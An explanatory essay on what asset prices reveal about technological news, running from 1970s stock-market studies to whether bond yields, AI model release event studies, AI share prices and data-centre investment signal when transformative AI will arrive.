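Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, doubt that Beaudry and Portier isolated news about technology. Surprise changes in current productivity and the share-price movements unrelated to them together leave about a third of the variation in productivity over a business cycle unexplained.

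Barsky and Sims reversed the procedure. They searched for the combination of surprises in seven variables, including share prices and consumer confidence, that best accounted for productivity over the next ten years but had no immediate effect on it. This combination explains over 40% of the unpredictable variation in productivity ten years ahead.

Share prices still jump when good news arrives, as in the original finding. But output, hours worked and investment fall at first, while consumption rises. Basic theory predicts this, because people who expect to be richer want to spend more and work less. Real interest rates also appear to rise, as the Ramsey rule predicts, but the estimated increase is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

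Kurmann and Mertens (2013), in a comment also titled *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations*, found a mathematical problem in Beaudry and Portier's larger models, which add consumption, investment or hours worked. These models need extra conditions to produce a unique answer. Two of these conditions are that a certain kind of shock has no permanent effect on productivity and that it has none on consumption. But the models already assume that productivity and consumption share the same long-run trend, so the second condition follows from the first. It is like solving for x and y from x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20. Infinitely many answers fit the models too, and Beaudry and Portier's software had picked one arbitrarily.

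When Kurmann and Mertens assumed separate trends instead, the supposed good news lowered productivity for ten years or more. The model with only share prices and productivity does have a unique solution, so the evidence that share prices lead productivity is unaffected. The estimates of how much news contributes to booms are much less reliable.

### Measuring the news directly

Economists still disagree about how quickly technological news affects productivity. In *Estimating Macroeconomic News and Surprise Shocks*, Kilian, Plante and Richter (2023) tested methods like Barsky and Sims's on data simulated from model economies, where they knew the right answer, and found large errors. In *Max-Share Misidentification*, Dou, Ho and Lubik (2023) found that other influences make up at least a third of one leading estimate of productivity news.

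Kilian and colleagues got more accurate results in their simulations by adding a direct measure of technological news. For the real economy, they used either research spending or an index of new technical standards in computing and communications. Companies often need such standards before they can use a technology widely. The table compares results from the standards index with those from the usual method for 1960 to 2014.

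| Unpredictable variation that news explains | Usual method | With standards index |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, after 5 years | 26% | 2% |
| Productivity, after 20 years | 72% | 24% |
| Output, after 5 years | 88% | 24% |
| Share prices, after 1 year | 35% | 3% |
| Share prices, after 20 years | 34% | 15% |

Share prices rise on good news in both sets of estimates. But if the right-hand column is correct, almost all of a typical year's surprise in share prices is unrelated to future productivity. Standards in one field can't capture all technological news, so the true figures may be higher. However, Kilian and colleagues' simulations suggest their method works well even when the measure misses half of the news.

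Share prices in a single industry may predict productivity growth better than the whole market does. A doctoral dissertation, *Is the IT Revolution Over?*, finds that the price of information technology shares relative to their dividends explains nearly half of the variation in later productivity growth. But information technology has produced only one large productivity boom, so this relationship may depend heavily on the years around 2000.

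### How computers could have lowered share prices

*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that a major technology can lower a stock market index before raising it. Existing companies have equipment, skills and managers suited to the old methods. The companies that will replace them are still private, or do not exist yet, so the index leaves them out.

Suppose existing companies earn £10 a year and investors discount future earnings at 10%. Investors then learn that in ten years new companies will take over and earn £15 a year, while the old companies will earn nothing. The new companies list their shares five years after the news.

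| | Old companies | New companies | Stock market index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | £100 | none | £100 |
| Just after the news | £61 | £58, unlisted | £61 |
| Five years later | £38 | £93, now listed | £131 |

The index falls by 39% and later more than doubles, although investors change their forecast only once. When the news arrives, the value of all companies, including unlisted ones, rises by 19%.

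*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the total value of the American stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, stayed there for about ten years and reached 132% by 1996. Companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 contributed less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. The rest came from companies that listed later, such as Microsoft, which listed in 1986.

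*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) argues that investors in the early 1970s foresaw all this. Intel had developed its second microprocessor by late 1972, and hobbyists could buy simple personal computers within two years. Hobijn and Jovanovic also have to assume that takeovers were difficult. Otherwise, buyers would have acquired and modernised the companies that resisted computers, and those companies' shares would not have fallen as much.

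They support this explanation with evidence on which shares fell. In 1973 and 1974, industries that used information technology heavily lost the most, and service companies did worse than many manufacturers. Small companies' shares then outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982. Jovanovic thinks this happened because large companies resisted the new technology. A wave of takeovers followed in the 1980s.

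But new companies probably displaced old ones too slowly to explain the whole fall. Jovanovic finds that companies listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of the market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If shares yield 3% and investors learn that dividends will grow that much more slowly forever, prices should drop by 29%. The S&P 500's price-to-earnings ratio fell by 62% between December 1972 and December 1974, from 19.5 to 7.5.

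The date of the news is also uncertain. Greenwood and Jovanovic put it in the late 1960s, before Intel made its first microprocessor, while Hobijn and Jovanovic's argument requires only that investors knew by early 1973. Jovanovic acknowledges that the American data cover just one transition from an old economy to a new one.

### Oil and inflation

The steepest part of the fall began in late 1973, when oil exporters announced an embargo. Energy prices rose 34% after inflation over 1973 and 1974. Jovanovic objects that oil was too small a part of companies' costs to matter much, and that shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others. He adds that an oil shock should hurt current profits more than future ones, which would raise share prices relative to profits.

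Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, agree that stocks did not fall most in the industries with the highest energy bills. They argue that expensive energy hurt companies mainly by encouraging a switch to energy-saving equipment, which made their existing machines obsolete. If so, stocks should have fallen most in the industries that later cut their energy costs most. They did tend to fall more in those industries, but the correlation of 0.28 accounts for less than a tenth of the differences in stock declines between manufacturing industries.

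They also answer the point about future profits. US government forecasters predicted in 1977 that energy prices would keep rising until 1990, so investors had reason to expect lasting damage. In the published version of their study (2010), obsolescence due to oil prices explains a third of the fall in companies' market value relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Adding the government's subsidies for new equipment raises the share explained to more than half.

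Alpanda and Peralta-Alva object to the computer explanation because, in a model they cite, a technology good enough to cause the observed fall would also have doubled investment, which did not happen. But their own examples of energy-saving technology include computer-aided design, numerically controlled machines and information networks. It may therefore be hard to tell whether an industry lost value because its machines wasted energy or because they lacked computers.

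Inflation is another possible cause. Franco Modigliani and Richard Cohn argued in 1979 that it led investors to undervalue shares. Suppose a share pays £1 a year, rising with prices, and investors want a 5% return after inflation. The share is worth £20 whatever the inflation rate. If inflation is 5% and investors discount at 10% but forget that the dividend will rise, they will pay only £10. This mistake could explain why share prices recovered as inflation came down in the 1980s, but not why shares in some industries fell much further than others.

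### Valuing patents one at a time

Event studies avoid some of these problems because they cover only a few days. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, by Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman (2017), uses them to value American patents granted since 1926, by measuring how the owner's share price moves, relative to the market, just after the patent office announces the grant.

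If a company worth £1 billion gains 0.4% when it is granted a patent, the patent appears to be worth £4 million. But if investors had already put the chance of a grant at 50%, half of the patent's value was already in the share price, so the patent is worth £8 million. Ordinary price movements are often larger than 0.4%, so the researchers attribute only part of each movement to the patent, and any single valuation is rough.

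They found that patents with higher values later received more citations, much as Nicholas found for the 1920s. Companies with valuable patents then grew faster, while their competitors lost ground. When they added up the values for the whole economy, high totals tended to come before faster growth in output and productivity.

The total is hard to interpret because it doesn't subtract competitors' losses. If a patent is worth £8 million to its owner but costs a rival £5 million in profits, the owner's share price still reflects the full £8 million. The share price also excludes customers' gains.

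Kilian and colleagues tested a quarterly series based on these patent values as a measure of technological news. They required that good news raise productivity and output in the long run, and that its effect peak after more than three years. The patent series failed both conditions, while measures based on research spending and technical standards met them. The failure may be partly due to timing, since a company can start using an invention well before it receives the patent. Still, the result suggests that patent values are more useful for identifying which companies will grow than for forecasting the whole economy.

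### Opposite readings of the same index

American productivity growth slowed after 1973 and stayed slow until the mid-1990s. If share prices usually fall before productivity disappoints, as Beaudry and Portier's results imply, the crash of 1973–74 was a correct forecast of that slowdown. Hobijn and Jovanovic's account instead implies that investors correctly foresaw the computer revolution. The index alone cannot show which outcome investors expected, or whether they were simply reacting to oil and inflation.

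A rising index is ambiguous too. Good news about technology can move the market either way, even when it doesn't threaten existing companies, because it raises the discount rate as well as expected profits. An index could also rise because investors have become less worried that a new technology will displace the companies in it.

Comparing companies would help to separate these explanations. Pessimism about the economy should lower the value of all companies, while an expected technological revolution should lower the value of old companies and raise the value of new ones. But most of the new companies had no share price in 1973.

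## What the record implies for reading AI timelines from prices

Because the same news can push a stock index up or down, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to judge *AI timelines*, which are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. They argue that people who expect AI to make everyone rich soon have little reason to save, and people who expect it to kill everyone soon have none, so either expectation should raise long-term real interest rates now.

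Chow and colleagues noted that the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. From these low rates, they concluded that transformative AI was probably more than 30 to 50 years away, or that investors were making an enormous mistake.

Rates have not risen much since then. The ten-year inflation-linked bond in the United States yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022 and roughly 1.9% in April 2026, according to State Street, an asset manager. Meanwhile, Andrews and Farboodi report that by autumn 2023 users of the forecasting website Metaculus consistently put the chance of AI matching human intelligence before 2040 above 95%. Bond investors may disagree with these forecasters, or they may agree but not expect such an AI to transform the economy.

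### How large the signal should be

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI, if it goes well, as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Under the Ramsey rule with ρ = 1% and σ = 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate by 28 points, from 3% to 31%. They also estimate from inflation-linked bonds that the real rate is 0.60 points higher for each extra point of expected growth, which implies a rise of about 17 points. Real rates in their essay's data never exceeded 5%, so a rise of either size would be much larger than the effects of the wars, default scares and measurement errors that obscure the British record.

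But these figures assume that investors are certain of the change and expect it immediately. The effect is much smaller if they are unsure. A bond that pays £100 in thirty years is worth little or nothing to someone who will be thousands of times richer or dead by then. Investors who see a 25% chance of either outcome will therefore pay about 25% less for the bond. Spread over thirty years, that discount adds only one percentage point to the yield.

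| Chance of transformative AI before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield (points) | Rise in a 30-year yield (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 15.2 | 4.8 |

*Starting from a yield of 2%, and treating the bond as worthless if transformative AI arrives in time.*

These are upper limits, because an AI boom that began in the ninth year would leave a ten-year bond with most of its value. Chow and colleagues' model, which spreads the possible arrival over many years, gives effects of a similar size. A 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the 30-year rate by about three percentage points, a 20% chance by 1.1 points and a 10% chance by half a point. Raising the chance that AI turns out to be deadly from 0% to 100% changes the predicted rate in the model only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

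Events unrelated to AI can move real interest rates as much as a change in expectations about AI would. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. If all investors had come to believe in a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the rate would have risen by about half as much.

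Low rates are good evidence that investors in 2022 did not expect transformative AI very soon. If they had seen a 50% chance of it by 2032, the 30-year rate would have been 6.5 percentage points higher, an obvious increase. Low rates are much weaker evidence about whether investors put the chance at zero or 10%.

### Lithium, Challenger and forecasts of growth

Even if investors clearly do not expect transformative AI soon, they could be wrong. To support their trust in markets, Chow and colleagues point out that lithium shares soared after the hydrogen bomb tests. They also cite the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Before anyone had published a definite cause, investors seemed to have worked out that the supplier responsible was Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets.

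The faulty seal in the rocket, like the lithium in the bomb, already existed, and some people had worried about it. Traders also had only a few companies to choose from. Nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive, so there is no equivalent secret to leak. The closest equivalent is what employees and outside testers know about the quality of unreleased AI models, but they still have to guess how those models will affect the economy.

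Earlier growth accelerations are a closer comparison, but none is a clear case of bond yields anticipating faster growth. Real yields rose during the American productivity boom of the 1990s, but they peaked about halfway through it. Yields fell in the 1920s, when factory productivity was growing fast. British growth changed too little to show up in consol yields, and East Asian governments controlled interest rates. The American boom raised productivity growth by 1.9 percentage points. Investors in a free bond market have never had to price a change like the one Chow and colleagues describe, which is about fifteen times larger.

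Chow and colleagues reply that investors have a strong incentive to get this right. They estimate that if rates should be three percentage points higher, easily $1 trillion is at stake in the American government bond market alone. Some people have made the bet, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote publicly that he had sold 30-year government bonds short.

However, a bet like this pays only when other investors change their minds. Someone who is right about 2040 may have to hold the position for a decade. A rise in bond prices could force them to give up before then, just as rising share prices forced out people who shorted internet stocks too early. Chow and colleagues also point out that the bet would never pay if AI killed everyone without warning. They suggest borrowing cheaply and spending the money now instead, which makes sense even if the market never corrects.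 But few people can borrow enough at government rates to influence the market.

### Would rates rise at all?

Investors might also foresee transformative AI without interest rates rising. In Caleb Maresca's model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth reaches 11%. According to the abstract quoted on Marginal Revolution, bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, while the extra return that investors require on shares grows from 6% to over 20%.

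Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may gain little from this, and their work may become less valuable.

Suppose workers expect AI to reduce their consumption by 1% a year. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, the Ramsey rule gives them an interest rate of zero, even if company owners are getting richer so quickly that the whole economy grows by 11%. The owners would want to borrow at that rate, and their borrowing would push it up. The market rate therefore depends on how much the owners can borrow and how much risk they are willing to take.

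Chow and colleagues considered a similar objection and argued that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so a rich minority's wish to borrow and spend would dominate. They added that growth of 30% a year would hardly be possible without benefits for the whole economy. Maresca's model has growth of only 11%, so it does not directly contradict the second point, but it shows that economists can reach opposite conclusions by changing their assumptions about who holds the bonds.

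Risk can have nearly as large an effect. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from AI investment and stock market value that expected long-run growth is about 7% a year. Under the simple Ramsey rule with σ = 1, expected growth that high would raise the safe rate by about five percentage points. In their model, the rate rises by only half a point, because growth is so uncertain that investors want the safety of bonds. If they are right, investors could already expect growth to more than triple with little effect on bond yields.

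Central bankers also disagree about how AI will affect interest rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, and former governor Stephen Miran argue that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

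### Yields around AI model releases

An event study should show which way AI news moves interest rates, if it moves them at all. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

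To check whether this could be chance, they drew 5,000 random sets of dates, each with as many dates in each year as there were releases. Yields rarely moved as much around the random dates. After allowing for the many bonds tested, they put the probability of such a result arising by chance at about 4% using 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% using 30.

They then used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI around 17 of the releases and pushed it back around 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 and did not change significantly around the 13. With the shorter window, a fall at least as large as the one around the 17 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

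In a standard model, a fall in yields means that investors have become more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about an extreme outcome such as extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 points a year. Over 30 releases that comes to about 1.5 points, most of the growth a rich economy normally has. Alternatively, each release could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for faster AI progress to have either effect, so they consider other explanations:

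- AI may leave bondholders worse off, as in Maresca's model.
- Most of the gains may go to rich households, which save much of what they receive. The economist Ricardo Caballero has a model in which this extra saving lowers interest rates.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make American government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer this as another way to read the falling yields.

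The cost of insuring against an American default did not clearly fall around the releases, which is some evidence against the last explanation. None of the three readily explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. Even around the 13 disappointing releases, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that AI would match human intelligence by 2040.

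The finding itself may not be reliable. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so every trading day that year was within six weeks of a release. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it assumes that yields respond the same way to each release. It is also puzzling that neither the S&P 500 nor shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, moved consistently around the releases. News that changed investors' expectations for the whole economy might be expected to affect Nvidia too, although its share price may already have reflected some of that news.

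Christensen and Rudebusch reduce the overlap by looking at only three days around each piece of AI news. The four estimates of the long-run real rate they use fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points on those days in the first half of the decade. Over the same years, many estimates of that rate rose by about one percentage point. News about government deficits explains at most about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy explains none of it. If economists cannot explain a past rise of that size, they probably will not be able to tell whether AI caused a future one.

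The release studies are fairly good evidence that bond investors react to AI, but weak evidence about what they expect from it. They also make it harder to treat low rates as a sign of long timelines, because rates seem to fall when progress is faster than expected.

### AI shares and the building boom

Investors in AI companies look far more enthusiastic than bondholders, but high share prices are weak evidence of when transformative AI will arrive, because they depend on both the timing and the size of expected profits. At a 10% discount rate, a company that will start earning £100 a year after five years, and continue indefinitely, is worth about £620 today. A company that will start earning £259 a year after fifteen years is worth the same. A company's share price can also rise because investors expect it to take profits from a rival, even if their view of AI's effect on the economy hasn't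 changed.

Chow and colleagues add that shares would be worthless if AI caused extinction, so investors who expected AI soon but feared extinction might pay less for them. A government might also seize a company that developed transformative AI. The company that succeeds may not be publicly traded, just as Ford wasn't when investors were choosing among carmakers.

Spending on data centres might seem better evidence because companies are committing their own money, but the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that total capital spending is an imperfect measure of AI investment. The totals include spending on other things, and the companies increasingly lease data centres instead of building them. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five large American technology companies increased their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025.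 It projects more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash their businesses generate for the first time.

Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment in the United States from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. He finds that this is a larger share than went into the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, gives the railroads' share as 2.24%.

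The comparison is between forecast AI investment and actual railway investment. The research group Epoch AI puts AI infrastructure at about 0.8% of American GDP in early 2026 (Juniewicz 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). Investment would have to rise to several times that share to match the forecast. Even then, it would be only half as large, as a share of GDP, as British railway investment in 1847, which reached 7.3% shortly before dividends collapsed.

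Spending on this scale does not require transformative AI either. A 10% return on $10.3 trillion, after replacing worn-out equipment, would be about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3% of the GDP implied by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures. AI companies could earn this if they raised output by 3% once and kept all the gain, or raised it by 10% and kept under a third. An economy growing by 30% a year would add ten times that 3% gain every year. Wachter and Wachter's estimates are similarly broad, with scenarios that add 5 to 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030.

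In one respect, AI investment is better evidence about timing than railway investment was. Railway investors could wait twenty years for traffic, because the track and embankments would still be there. About two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre is computing equipment, which companies usually write off within about six years, so its buyers must expect customers fairly soon. But customers for AI services could arrive many years before AI transforms the economy, or even if it never does.

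Past investors with expectations like these were often too early. EconoFact notes that people have often taken longer than expected to develop the skills and products that a new technology needs, and that companies can fail to turn real economic gains into enough profit. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that AI companies are relying more on debt, including leases and private loans. Debt ruined the Northern Pacific and the builders of fibre-optic networks because their customers came later than expected.

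### How far low rates should change an estimate

How much we can learn from low interest rates depends on how often rates would be low even if transformative AI were near. Imagine 200 worlds like ours, with transformative AI near in 100 of them and far off in the other 100. Before we look at interest rates, the chance that it is near is 50%. Suppose rates are low in 95 of the 100 worlds where it is far off.

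If markets miss the approach of transformative AI 20% of the time, rates are also low in 20 of the 100 worlds where it is near. That brings the number of worlds with low rates to 115, and AI is near in 17% of them. If markets miss it 60% of the time, AI is near in 60 of the 155 worlds with low rates, or 39%. The table shows how the probability that AI is near depends on the miss rate and on the probability someone assigned to it beforehand.

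| How often markets miss it | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 60% | 14% | 39% | 72% |
| 95% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The historical record contains at most two usable cases, too few to estimate the miss rate. Markets roughly anticipated the American boom of the 1990s, at least in direction. The 1920s look like a miss, although government debt repayments were probably also lowering yields.

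Someone who started with no idea of the miss rate and counted one success and one miss should estimate it at about 50%, though anything from 14% to 86% would remain plausible. A 50% miss rate would lower an estimate of 50% to 34%. The same estimate would fall to 26% if only the 1990s success were counted, and to 41% if only the 1920s miss were. These changes are modest and are based on accelerations far smaller than the one AI might bring.

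A miss might be less likely because a change this large would be harder to overlook. But rates would rise only if investors saw transformative AI coming, gave it a high enough chance, and responded as the Ramsey rule predicts. If there is a 70% chance that they foresee it clearly and a 70% chance that rates then rise, the miss rate is 51%. Lowering it to 20% requires both chances to be about 90%. The mixed record on foresight does not justify 90% for the first, and the disagreement between Chow and colleagues and Maresca makes it hard to justify for the second. A miss rate of 60% is easier to defend than 20%, though this is a judgment about the arguments, not a measured frequency.

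High rates would be much more informative than low ones. In the example with a 60% miss rate, rates are high in 40% of the worlds where AI is near and in only 5% of those where it is not, so seeing high rates would raise the estimated probability that AI is near from 50% to 89%. That figure depends on false alarms being rare. Real rates were also high in the early 1980s, when nobody was expecting transformative AI, and if false alarms happened 20% of the time, the estimate would rise only to 67%.
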